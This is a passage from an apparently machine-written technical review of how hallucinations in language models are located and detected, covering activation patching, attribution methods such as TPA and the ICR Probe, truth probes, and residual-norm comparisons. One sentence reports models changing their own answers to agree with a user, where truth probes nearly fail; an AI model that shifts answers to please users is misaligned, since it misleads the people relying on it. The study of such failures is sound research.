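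The large effects in the early layers probably arose because patching disrupted the model's reading of the text, rather than transferring a preference from one response to the other. Nadaf replaced each block's output at every token position, using a response with different words. After such a replacement in layer 0, the later layers receive a mixture of two texts. The resulting change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average score difference of 6.4 between the two responses in a helpfulness pair. The experiment shows that the two rankings aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that patching found the layers where the preference forms.

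### What attribution has located

Studies of hallucination have attributed several different quantities to layers, which partly explains why their answers differ. O'Neill and colleagues used an observer model, which reads text that another system wrote. They gave the model a source passage with a continuation and trained a linear probe on its residual stream to predict whether the passage supported the continuation. They tested the probe on news summaries with invented details and on short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, such as a story in which a bald man goes for a haircut.

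O'Neill and colleagues used gradient-times-activation to trace the probe's score to a few MLPs. For a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 raised the hallucination score and the MLP in layer 9 lowered it. The other MLPs contributed very little, and the attention heads showed no consistent pattern. The same three layers stood out in all three datasets, although the analysis covered only the 100 examples in each that the probe most confidently classed as hallucinations.

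They describe this as late-layer MLP activity, but Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so layers 7 to 9 are late only relative to the probe. No layer after the tenth could have received any credit. The result shows which blocks wrote the information that the probe reads, not which blocks would cause a model to make an error of its own. The probe may also respond partly to repetition. On a large sample of ordinary text, it consistently gave its lowest scores to very repetitive passages.

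In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) had the 26-layer Gemma 2-2B answer questions about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They built a detection direction by subtracting the output-matrix rows for confident opening words such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". The model's final states for real and invented names differed by 49.8 units along this direction. MLPs contributed 42.3 of these units and attention 7.5. The MLP contribution came from many layers, with layers 18 to 25 each adding between 5 and 7 units.

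These shares depend on the chosen direction. That direction comes from the output matrix, so it may favour late layers, where the residual stream is closest to the form the matrix takes as input. A small share for attention doesn't mean that the model can work without it. When Galeone and colleagues switched off attention from layer 17 onwards, the model still answered 95% of real questions correctly and refused 75% of invented ones, up from 60%. When they switched it off from layer 13 onwards, it answered none of the real questions correctly. Each test used only about 20 questions of each kind.

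A more serious problem is that the model hardly seems to use the information along this direction. For the Norlandia question, its most probable next token was "Nor", the beginning of the invented name, and removing the whole component along the detection direction left that probability essentially unchanged. The 42.3 units show where the model writes a signal that separates real from invented names, but not which blocks made it continue with an invented answer.

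Evidence from realistic tasks suggests that errors may not come from a small set of blocks. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B operate live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list, often one that used a search box the page didn't have. They amplified each MLP's output tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to individual attention heads. Most changes had little effect, and the errors that some produced looked different from the model's usual ones. For example, amplifying the MLP in layer 15 produced a meaningless string of characters instead of a plausible but missing search box.

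They then changed several blocks at once, strengthening attention and weakening MLPs. The table shows how many invalid actions each combination corrected and how many valid ones it made invalid.

| Attention heads strengthened | MLPs weakened | Errors corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in layer 22 | 22, 23, 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All in layers 22 and 27 | 22, 23, 24 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
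| Ten with the largest measured effects | 13, 15, 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |

Strengthening every head in layer 22 worked better than strengthening heads chosen by their individual effects. In a separate patching test, Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the list of actions, then restored the model's original activations one location at a time. Restoring the residual stream in the last layer raised the probability of the word "Search" by 0.36, as expected so close to the output. The largest increase from restoring a single attention block was only 0.075, and the largest from restoring a single MLP was 0.067.

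Patching is also harder to apply to this kind of task. A clean test needs two prompts that differ in one respect, but each step on a website has its own page and history. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by deleting the action the model had correctly chosen. This led to an invalid action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs quickly diverged. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element, so it could recover the name from its history even when noise obscured the list. Short factual questions avoid many of these difficulties, so the spread of effects in this study doesn't rule out a more local cause for an error like "Chicago".

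### From attribution to a detector

A detector can use attribution without tracing an error to one block, as long as the pattern of contributions differs between right and wrong answers. ReDeEP and TPA apply this idea to answers based on a retrieved document.

ReDeEP (Sun et al., 2025) compares the contribution of attention heads that copy information from the document with that of MLPs that add knowledge stored in the model's weights. It treats an answer as suspect when stored knowledge dominates. One version scores individual tokens, and another, which generally works better, scores longer chunks of text.

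The interventions on the web agent applied the same idea by strengthening attention and weakening MLPs. They corrected fewer than one error in ten, so an imbalance between the two explains at most a small part of those errors.

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing the document with stored knowledge leaves out other influences. Their method divides each token's probability among seven sources: the user's question, the document, earlier words of the answer, the current token, the MLPs, the final normalisation and the starting vector.

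It begins by running the model on the question, the document and the finished answer. Before and after each block, TPA multiplies the residual stream by the output matrix, without the final normalisation, and records the probability of the token that actually comes next. A block's contribution is the change in this probability:

$$\Delta P = P(y \mid \text{stream after the block}) - P(y \mid \text{stream before the block})$$

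These changes, the starting value and the change from the final normalisation sum exactly to the model's output probability, because the intermediate values cancel. TPA then divides each attention block's contribution among its heads, and each head's share among the question, document, earlier answer tokens and current token according to the head's attention weights.

Although the total is exact, each block's share depends on its position in the network. Suppose there are two candidate words and a block raises one word's logit lead over the other by 2. If the lead goes from -4 to -2, the word's probability rises by 0.10. If it goes from -1 to 1, the probability rises by 0.46. The block's share is more than four times as large in the second case, only because earlier blocks had already brought the word's logit closer to the other's.

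The division among heads is also approximate. TPA uses a softmax over the heads' logit contributions, which makes every share positive. In a block with two heads, if one adds 1 to the token's logit and the other subtracts 1, the second still receives 12% of the block's contribution. Lu and colleagues chose softmax because proportional division becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel.

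To turn the shares into a detector, TPA averages them separately for each part of speech, because a large MLP contribution may be normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. Seven sources and 18 grammatical categories give 126 numbers per answer, and a group of decision-tree classifiers learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate an error.

The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth. The NoVo detector uses the lengths of selected attention heads' outputs. Lu and colleagues had no ReDeEP result for Mistral.

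| Model | ReDeEP | NoVo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 0.84 | 0.91 |

TPA clearly beats ReDeEP, but its lead over NoVo is small except on Mistral, and on Llama-3 it has no lead over NoVo. The contribution of attribution itself is harder to judge because the seven shares add up to the output probability, which gives the classifier information about confidence as well as sources. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62 on Llama-3-8B, but it was not trained on labels or parts of speech. A fairer comparison would give the same classifier the output probabilities averaged by part of speech. The perplexity results for the two Llama-2 models don't help, since they are identical to four decimal places and at least one set is probably a copying error.

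ReDeEP and TPA assume that the document contains the right information, so they test whether an answer is faithful to a source. If a document wrongly said that Obama was born in Chicago, a model that answered "Honolulu" from memory would show the pattern that ReDeEP treats as suspect, while one that copied "Chicago" would look reliable. The two papers' results therefore provide little evidence about failures to recall a fact from memory, where there is no document to check the answer against.

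The ICR Probe works without a document. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether attention or the MLP dominates each layer's update. Their method compares the attention weights with the direction in which the residual stream moved. They chose this over comparing the sizes of the two outputs because the MLP takes the attention output as input and may only reinforce it.

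For each token, it averages the attention weights over all heads to get a distribution over the tokens in the text. It then takes the layer's whole update, $\Delta h = a_l + m_l$, and measures how far this points towards the hidden state $h_j$ of each token $j$:

$$p_j = \frac{\Delta h \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

A softmax turns these projections into a second distribution. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. The calculation uses only the tokens that receive the most attention. A low score means that the update points towards the tokens that received attention. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention dominates and a high score as a sign that the MLP does. The detector averages each layer's scores over all tokens, and a small neural network trained on labelled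 answers combines the averages.

This interpretation is open to doubt. Attention transforms each token's vector before adding it to the residual stream, so the update may not point towards the original vector even when attention supplied all of it. In an experiment on Gemma-2, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the attention weights in the comparison with equal weights for every token, and the AUROC fell only from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80. This suggests that most of the signal came from how the update's projections were spread across tokens, not from how well they matched attention.

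Across three models and four question-answering datasets, the ICR Probe had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.84 and beat the other methods in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA did better, as it also did in the TriLens comparison. For these two models, reading the hidden state directly, as SAPLMA does, worked better on the kind of question where retrieval errors arise.

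The middle layers carried useful information in Gemma-2. On TriviaQA, leaving out layers 15 to 28 lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72, compared with 0.77 without the later layers and 0.79 without the early ones. But on HaluEval, the later layers mattered most. As with any probe, these results don't show where the error began.

Averaging over tokens also hides how much the scores vary within an answer. When asked how large a business district in the Philippines was, a model answered "18.5 hectares" instead of 100. The ICR Probe gave the token "hectares" only a 0.04 chance of being correct, but gave the "8" a 0.99 chance. In a different answer, which was correct, it gave a blank space a 0.06 chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probe works mainly on the tokens that carry the answer and that the others add noise.

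The patterns that TPA's classifier learns can differ between models. In Llama-2-7B, a large contribution from the final normalisation to the numerals in an answer was a strong sign of hallucination, but in Llama-2-13B it was a sign that the answer was faithful to its source.

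## False answers produced by the same route as true ones

If a model has learned to link Barack Obama with Chicago, the link can lead it to a true answer or a false one. Cheang and colleagues count "Chicago" as correct after "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it is wrong after "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama taught law in Chicago and took his degrees in New York and Massachusetts, so the first prompt should say "taught", but the example still works with that change. If the model produces "Chicago" in the same way both times, its activations may give little sign of which answer is false.

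Cheang and colleagues give the contrasting example "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has no information about this person might still write "Portland", a guess that hardly depends on her name. They call this an unassociated hallucination and expected it to look different inside the model. More broadly, they claim that hidden states mainly show whether a model is using stored information about the subject, not whether that information is true.

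### Sorting the errors

To test this, they turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Every prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be correct answers to the same question. The data therefore doesn't include the Chicago error.

They ran each prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, and measured how far the output distribution moved:

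$$s(x) = \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\; p_{\text{blocked}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the ICR score also uses. The cutoff $\tau$ was the average of $s(x)$ over the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues classed a wrong answer as associated if its shift exceeded $\tau$ and as unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
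|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but these shares depend on the cutoff, $\tau$. For example, if three correct answers have shifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, $\tau$ is 0.4. A wrong answer with a shift of 0.35 then counts as unassociated, although it depends on the subject more than the correct answer with a shift of 0.2 does. The unassociated group can therefore include errors that depend moderately on the subject.

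The label also doesn't indicate whether the model has stored the right answer. A model may have a strong but false association with a person's name and no record of who that person's father was, so an associated hallucination is not always a retrieval error.

### The route through the network

Cheang and colleagues then corrupted the subject's vectors, blocked attention from the last token to the subject over five layers at a time, and corrupted the last token's vector. For correct answers, corrupting the subject had the largest effect on the output in early layers, blocking attention in middle layers, and corrupting the last token in later layers, as the three-step account of recall predicts. Associated errors showed the same pattern, but the effects were substantially weaker for unassociated errors.

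The last token's vectors showed a similar pattern. In LLaMA's early layers, these vectors were nearly parallel within each group, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because information about different people had made the vectors diverge. For unassociated errors, it fell only to about 0.5.

The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups form separate clusters, on a scale from -1 to 1. In LLaMA, comparing each type of error with correct answers gave a coefficient of 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors. A value near zero means that the two groups overlap heavily overall, but they could still differ along a few of the vector's thousands of dimensions.

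### Associated errors and popular subjects

The groups also differ in how well known their subjects are. Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a person appears in the training data. The table shows LLaMA's results.

| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

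Even for the most popular people, most errors were unassociated. A perfect filter for those errors would leave 66 of every 100 answers, but 14 of the 66, or about one in five, would still be wrong. This matters in practice because famous people probably make up a larger share of users' questions than of a random sample of Wikidata.

### What the detectors could separate

Cheang and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. In a separate test, they sampled five answers per prompt and scored how well the answers agreed in meaning. All values are AUROC.

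| Method | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Probe on attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
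| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The Mistral values for the subject-token probe and for popularity come from the paper's table with confidence intervals. The main table gives different numbers for both. Its subject-token row matches the popularity row in the table with confidence intervals, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

Output probability detected associated errors no better than chance. A test set with LLaMA's natural mix of errors would hide this failure, because only one error in six is associated and the overall AUROC would still be about 0.80.

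The hidden-state probes did better. The 95% confidence interval for LLaMA's last-token probe ran from 0.66 to 0.72, clearly above chance. Popularity can't explain this result, since page views alone scored 0.48. The probe would still make a poor detector, because with a cutoff of 0.5 it caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. The corresponding figures for unassociated errors were 87% and 8%.

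This probe read only the last layer, apparently at the position that predicts the answer. A middle layer, or a position after the answer, might carry more information. Part of the 0.69 could also come from signals unrelated to truth. For example, if LLaMA answered one type of question correctly more often than others, a probe could raise its score by recognising the question type.

In its first version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) claims that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states and that associated errors leave "no internal cues". The July 2026 version claims only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall and that the cues are limited, which fits an AUROC of 0.69 better.

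### Training a model to refuse

If associated errors have no common internal pattern, it should be hard to teach a model to refuse the questions that cause them. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. Both copies were also trained on 1,000 correct answers they were meant to keep.

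The first copy refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. The second copy refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors, the kind it was trained on.

The first copy refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Its refusals therefore did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

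### How much of the similarity is built in

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to have a large effect on associated errors, because they used attention blocking to define those errors. They regard the interventions on the subject's vectors and the last token as independent support.

Corrupting the subject's vectors and blocking attention to the subject are not fully independent interventions, because the vectors can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to them. If blocking attention changes an answer a lot, corrupting the vectors will usually change it too.

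The labelling rule is also likely to put the more confident errors in the associated group. Suppose that blocking the subject removes the chosen word from the output and leaves the other words in the same proportions. The divergence is then 0.53 nats if the word had a probability of 0.9, but only 0.04 if it had a probability of 0.1. Having more confident errors in the group would make output probability look worse as a detector, and could also explain why Mistral's score was slightly below 0.5.

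Much of the probes' success on unassociated errors may come from detecting unfamiliar names. On LLaMA, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but page views alone reached 0.87 without any access to the model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish model family, finds that models recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers about equally popular people.

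The experiments also test only two models of similar size, on short completions about people, so they don't show whether the results hold for long answers or reasoning models.

### Tests that define association differently

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid the circular label by controlling the association in the training data. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained small GPT-2-style models on some of these people and kept others for testing.

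As $\rho$ rose to 0.9, perplexity, entropy, an attention score and linear probes became much worse at detecting hallucinations. The same happened with continued training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Refusal training also became less effective, and larger models, with up to one billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones.

These experiments support the claim that a strong association can make both output scores and probes fail as detectors. But the held-out people were new to the model, so it had no fact to recall and could only guess from the surname. That differs from answering "Chicago" for a person whose birthplace the model has stored.

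Wang and colleagues also tested the detectors on real questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They measured association by how often the entities in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, every detector got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. GPT-5 became more confident and more consistent as overlap increased, but the researchers couldn't test probes on it because they had no access to its activations.

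*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to testing retrieval errors. In its opening example, a model must say which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with a group called the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, possibly because it links him more strongly with the label.

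The main tests used similar questions about scientists, including a subset for which the researchers had checked that the model could recall the relevant facts. The tests replaced one keyword at a time with an average vector and measured how far the preference between the two candidates moved. The average change was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so right answers depended on individual keywords at least as much as wrong ones did.

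On this subset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 with Llama-3.1-8B. The ICR Probe scored 0.57, SAPLMA 0.67 and the best hidden-state method 0.73. Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with output scores near chance and probes somewhat above it, although they used different questions and defined the errors differently.

### Studies that find a truth signal

Other researchers report that hidden states do encode truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews this work and cites a 2025 finding by Orgad and colleagues that the signal is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. They also reported that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, but that their probes transferred poorly between datasets.

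In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed alternative account. They trained probes on 12 models and four question-answering datasets, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's predictions for some answers but not others. For the answers whose predictions had not changed, removing the question entirely also made little difference. They conclude that truth signals take two routes, one that depends on information from the question and one that comes from the answer alone.

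Their probes also beat output scores. On Llama-3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.61 for the lowest token score in the answer. The results were closer on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, at 0.89 and 0.85.

These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues didn't separate associated from unassociated errors. A probe can reach 0.82 overall and still do badly on associated errors if they are a minority. One of Luo and colleagues' tests also leaves out associated errors, which are the hard case. They replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with another subject and found that the probe's classification often changed. If the question is now about a different state, "Columbia" is no longer associated with the subject, whereas "Chicago" is associated with Obama, but in the wrong relation.

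The division into two routes also needs more evidence. Answers whose verdict depended on the question were more accurate and involved more popular entities, which Luo and colleagues link to what the model knows. But the difference in accuracy could also arise if blocking the question pushes most verdicts towards "false". The verdicts that change would then mostly belong to answers the probe had accepted as true, and these would be more accurate whatever route the signal took.

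Many other studies give the model a finished statement to read. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the others. Their AUROC fell to about 0.55 when the model changed its own answer to agree with a user. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports good transfer between factual recall tasks but poor transfer to counting and multi-step arithmetic.

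Truth could be readable from a model that has just read a claim but not from one that is about to generate it. After reading "Obama was born in Chicago", a model can compare the whole claim with what it has learned, but when it is about to name his birthplace, there is no claim to check yet. The post-answer assessments that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma fit this explanation.

Probes may also detect properties of an answer that only tend to accompany errors. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that two internal scores detected irrelevant answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, but the best score for detecting severe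 factual errors about history had an AUROC of only 0.75.

Villuri and colleagues did find an internal signal of correctness in a more controlled test. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from given premises. It always answered yes, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's "yes" and "no" logits alone gave an AUROC of 0.89, and in a model with eight billion parameters the probe's advantage over this difference shrank to 0.008. Models can therefore encode whether a conclusion is correct, but this result concerns logical inference, not factual recall.

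### The consequence for the three signals

Let $r$ stand for everything a detector measures. If correct answers and associated errors produce the same distribution of measurements,

$$P(r \mid \text{correct}) = P(r \mid \text{associated error})$$

then no classifier that uses only $r$ can do better than an AUROC of 0.5. More training data would not help. The overlap in the hidden states of LLaMA and Mistral is large but incomplete, which leaves some room for a detector.

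In the tests on both models, output probability was almost the same for these false answers as for true ones. Cheang and colleagues didn't test logit-lens profiles or layer attribution, so what follows about them is a prediction. If "Chicago" comes from the subject's vector and reaches the last token through the same attention layers as a correct answer, its probability should rise at about the same depth, and attribution should give similar shares to the same blocks. The later, weaker rise that Jiang and colleagues saw in wrong answers may then come mostly from unassociated errors and evasive replies.

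A detector could still use information that these summaries discard. For example, a profile that tracks both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" could show that the rival answer also had strong support. Tong and colleagues found opposing effects in 19.3% of keyword pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for right ones, a difference too small to identify an individual error.

Changing the question works better in their tests. Their detector removes an influential keyword and checks how the model's preference between answers changes. If a misleading association produced the original answer, the model often switches to the correct one, whereas removing the evidence behind a correct answer tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier trained on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions whose facts the model knew, and 0.93 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without further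 training. On grade-school maths problems it reached only 0.75, below the 0.81 of the best hidden-state method. The standard version also needs a rival answer for comparison, which another language model had to supply for open-ended tasks.

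## When residual-norm comparisons can be trusted

Patching every block of a model is slow, and a trained probe needs labelled answers. Some researchers therefore use a simpler measurement, the length of the vectors inside the model, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries. Cheang and colleagues found that the vectors for people's names were slightly shorter on average when the model gave an unassociated false answer than when it answered correctly. Measuring such a difference takes little compute, but a vector's length doesn't show which answer the vector makes more likely.

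### The comparisons in use

Researchers make four main comparisons:

- the norm of the residual stream at a given layer, $\lVert h_l\rVert$
- the norm of a block's update, $\lVert a_l\rVert$ for attention or $\lVert m_l\rVert$ for the MLP, sometimes divided by the norm of the residual stream
- the ratio of the two updates within a layer, $\lVert m_l\rVert/\lVert a_l\rVert$
- the ratio of the average norm in one group of answers to the average in another

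All of these need only one forward pass, with no gradients and no output matrix. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that activation patching needs an extra forward pass for every layer and position. Testing 32 layers at 20 token positions would take 640 extra passes for one question.

Using norms instead of direct logit attribution saves much less computation, because direct logit attribution also needs just one forward pass. Anyone who can read an open-weight model's activations normally has its output matrix too. Norms are convenient mainly because they don't require candidate answers. A user has to know both words to divide the logit difference between "Chicago" and "Honolulu" among layers, but can measure the norm of the vector for "Barack Obama" without knowing either.

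### Why a norm is not a contribution

Apart from the final scaling, an MLP's direct contribution to the lead of one word over another is the dot product of its update with the logit-difference direction $d$. This depends on the angle $\theta$ between them as well as on their lengths:

$$d\cdot m_l = \lVert d\rVert\,\lVert m_l\rVert\cos\theta$$

Suppose the vectors have only two entries and $d$ is (0.8, -0.6). An update of (3, 4) has a norm of 5 but contributes 0.8 × 3 - 0.6 × 4 = 0, while an update of (0.8, -0.6) has a norm of 1 and contributes 1. Ranking the blocks by norm would put the one with no direct effect first. An update of (-0.8, 0.6) also has a norm of 1 but contributes -1, so the norm doesn't show whether a block pushed towards "Chicago" or away from it.

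The formula does show that a very small update can't make a large direct contribution, because that contribution is at most $\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert m_l\rVert$, since a cosine never exceeds 1. The update could still have a large indirect effect by changing what a later block does.

Another problem with the ratio of MLP to attention updates is that the two vectors may point in opposite directions. If the MLP exactly cancels the attention output, the ratio is 1 even though the layer adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoided this comparison in the ICR Probe because the MLP may only reinforce the attention output.

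### What else changes a norm

Residual norms usually grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of norm 1, the expected squared norms add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \textstyle\sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l\big\rVert^2\Big] = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u_l\rVert^2\big] = L$$

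The norm of the sum is then about $\sqrt{L}$, or 5 after 25 layers. Real updates aren't independent, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the residual stream's norm tends to grow when updates are at right angles to the stream or point partly in the same direction.

If the residual stream's norm grows with depth, later layers need larger updates to change its direction by the same amount. An update of norm 10 at right angles to the stream turns it by 45 degrees if the stream's norm is also 10, but by only about 6 degrees if the stream's norm is 100. Comparing raw update norms between layers can therefore exaggerate the importance of late layers.

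Dividing by the stream's norm corrects for this but can make late layers look unimportant. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured relative updates in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. The updates were fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. They grew again only in the last few layers.

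Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed and even less on later tokens. But these layers were about as important as earlier ones for the token the model was predicting. Relative norms were thus a reasonable guide to a layer's effect on later layers and tokens, but a poor guide to its effect on the current prediction, such as the choice between "Chicago" and "Honolulu".

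Update norms also depend on the design of the block. Most current models normalise a block's input but not its output. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) describes a design that normalises both. An update's norm then depends largely on the normalisation and its learned weights, so comparing it with one from a standard model makes little sense.

The final normalisation removes length, so doubling every entry of $h_L$ leaves the logits essentially unchanged. The blocks also normalise their inputs, so if the vector for one name is 5% shorter than the vector for another but points the same way, the next MLP receives the same input and produces the same update for both. That update changes the direction of the shorter vector slightly more. By contrast, the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied increase the norm and lower the model's confidence while hardly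 favouring any word.

A few very large entries can also dominate a norm. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), some activations are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and stay nearly constant whatever the input. A vector with 4,096 entries of size 1 has a norm of 64. Adding one entry of 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,002. Doubling the other 4,096 entries then raises it by only 0.6%, even though nearly all the information in the vector may have changed.

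These large values occur at particular positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the first token produced them in nearly all the models it examined, whatever word it was. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them by a similar mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that values at the affected token can be hundreds or thousands of times those at other tokens. An average over a whole prompt could therefore depend mostly on its first token and punctuation.

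### Tests against causal effects

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared how much each layer changed the hidden state's norm with how much accuracy the model lost when that layer was removed. It tested a Qwen and a Falcon model, both of which combine ordinary attention with another type of layer, and measured the norm changes on 512 tokens of Wikipedia text. The correlation was 0.55 for Qwen and 0.27 for Falcon, so norm change accounted for about 30% of the variation in accuracy loss for Qwen and 7% for Falcon.

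Norm change has some value as a predictor of the damage, and more than a logit-lens measure in the same study, which didn't significantly predict the damage in either model. But the first layer in Qwen had a far larger norm change than any other layer, and one extreme point can produce much of a correlation.

Other work on removing layers gives less support for using norms. *ReplaceMe* (2025) compared cosine and L2 distance as measures of how far a model's activations moved when a run of layers was removed. Choosing the run with the smallest cosine distance, which depends only on direction, preserved accuracy best, while small L2 distances often went with large losses in accuracy. However, *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that removing layers with little effect on direction could still cause large drops in performance.

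All these tests measure general performance after a layer is removed. A layer can be essential for processing any sentence yet have no particular role in producing a false answer about Obama's birthplace. No published test appears to compare residual norms with activation patching on false factual answers, so the evidence for using norms to locate such errors is still indirect.

### Combining length with direction

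Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, combine a norm with a measure of what a vector favours. Their method ranks input tokens, not layers, by their importance to a prediction. It applies the model's output step to each token's final vector and takes the logit of the answer the model chose. It then multiplies this by the norm of the token's starting vector:

$$s_i = \lVert h_0^{(i)}\rVert \times z_{\hat y}\big(h_L^{(i)}\big)$$

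Abbasi and colleagues tested each ranking by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. The table shows the average fall for LLaMA 2, fine-tuned on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging how two sentences relate logically (MNLI) and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

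| Ranking of tokens | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Norm only | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 |
| Logit only | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 |
| Norm times logit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 |

On its own, the norm was slightly useful on SST-2, no better than random on MNLI and worse than random on QNLI. Nearly all the combined method's success in LLaMA 2 came from the logit. The norm helped more in BERT, an older model, where it raised the SST-2 result from 0.364 to 0.423.

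NormXLogit doesn't show which layer caused an error, but the same idea applies to layers. Direct logit attribution already combines an update's length and direction, since $d\cdot m_l$ depends on both. If the candidate answers are available, there is little reason to use the norm alone.

### What a 5% gap is worth

Cheang and colleagues used norms to compare groups of answers. For each prompt, they averaged the norm over the tokens of the person's name, then averaged over all prompts in the group. With $\bar N$ for this group average, the ratio for unassociated errors at layer $l$ is

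$$R_l = \frac{\bar N_l(\text{unassociated errors})}{\bar N_l(\text{correct answers})}$$

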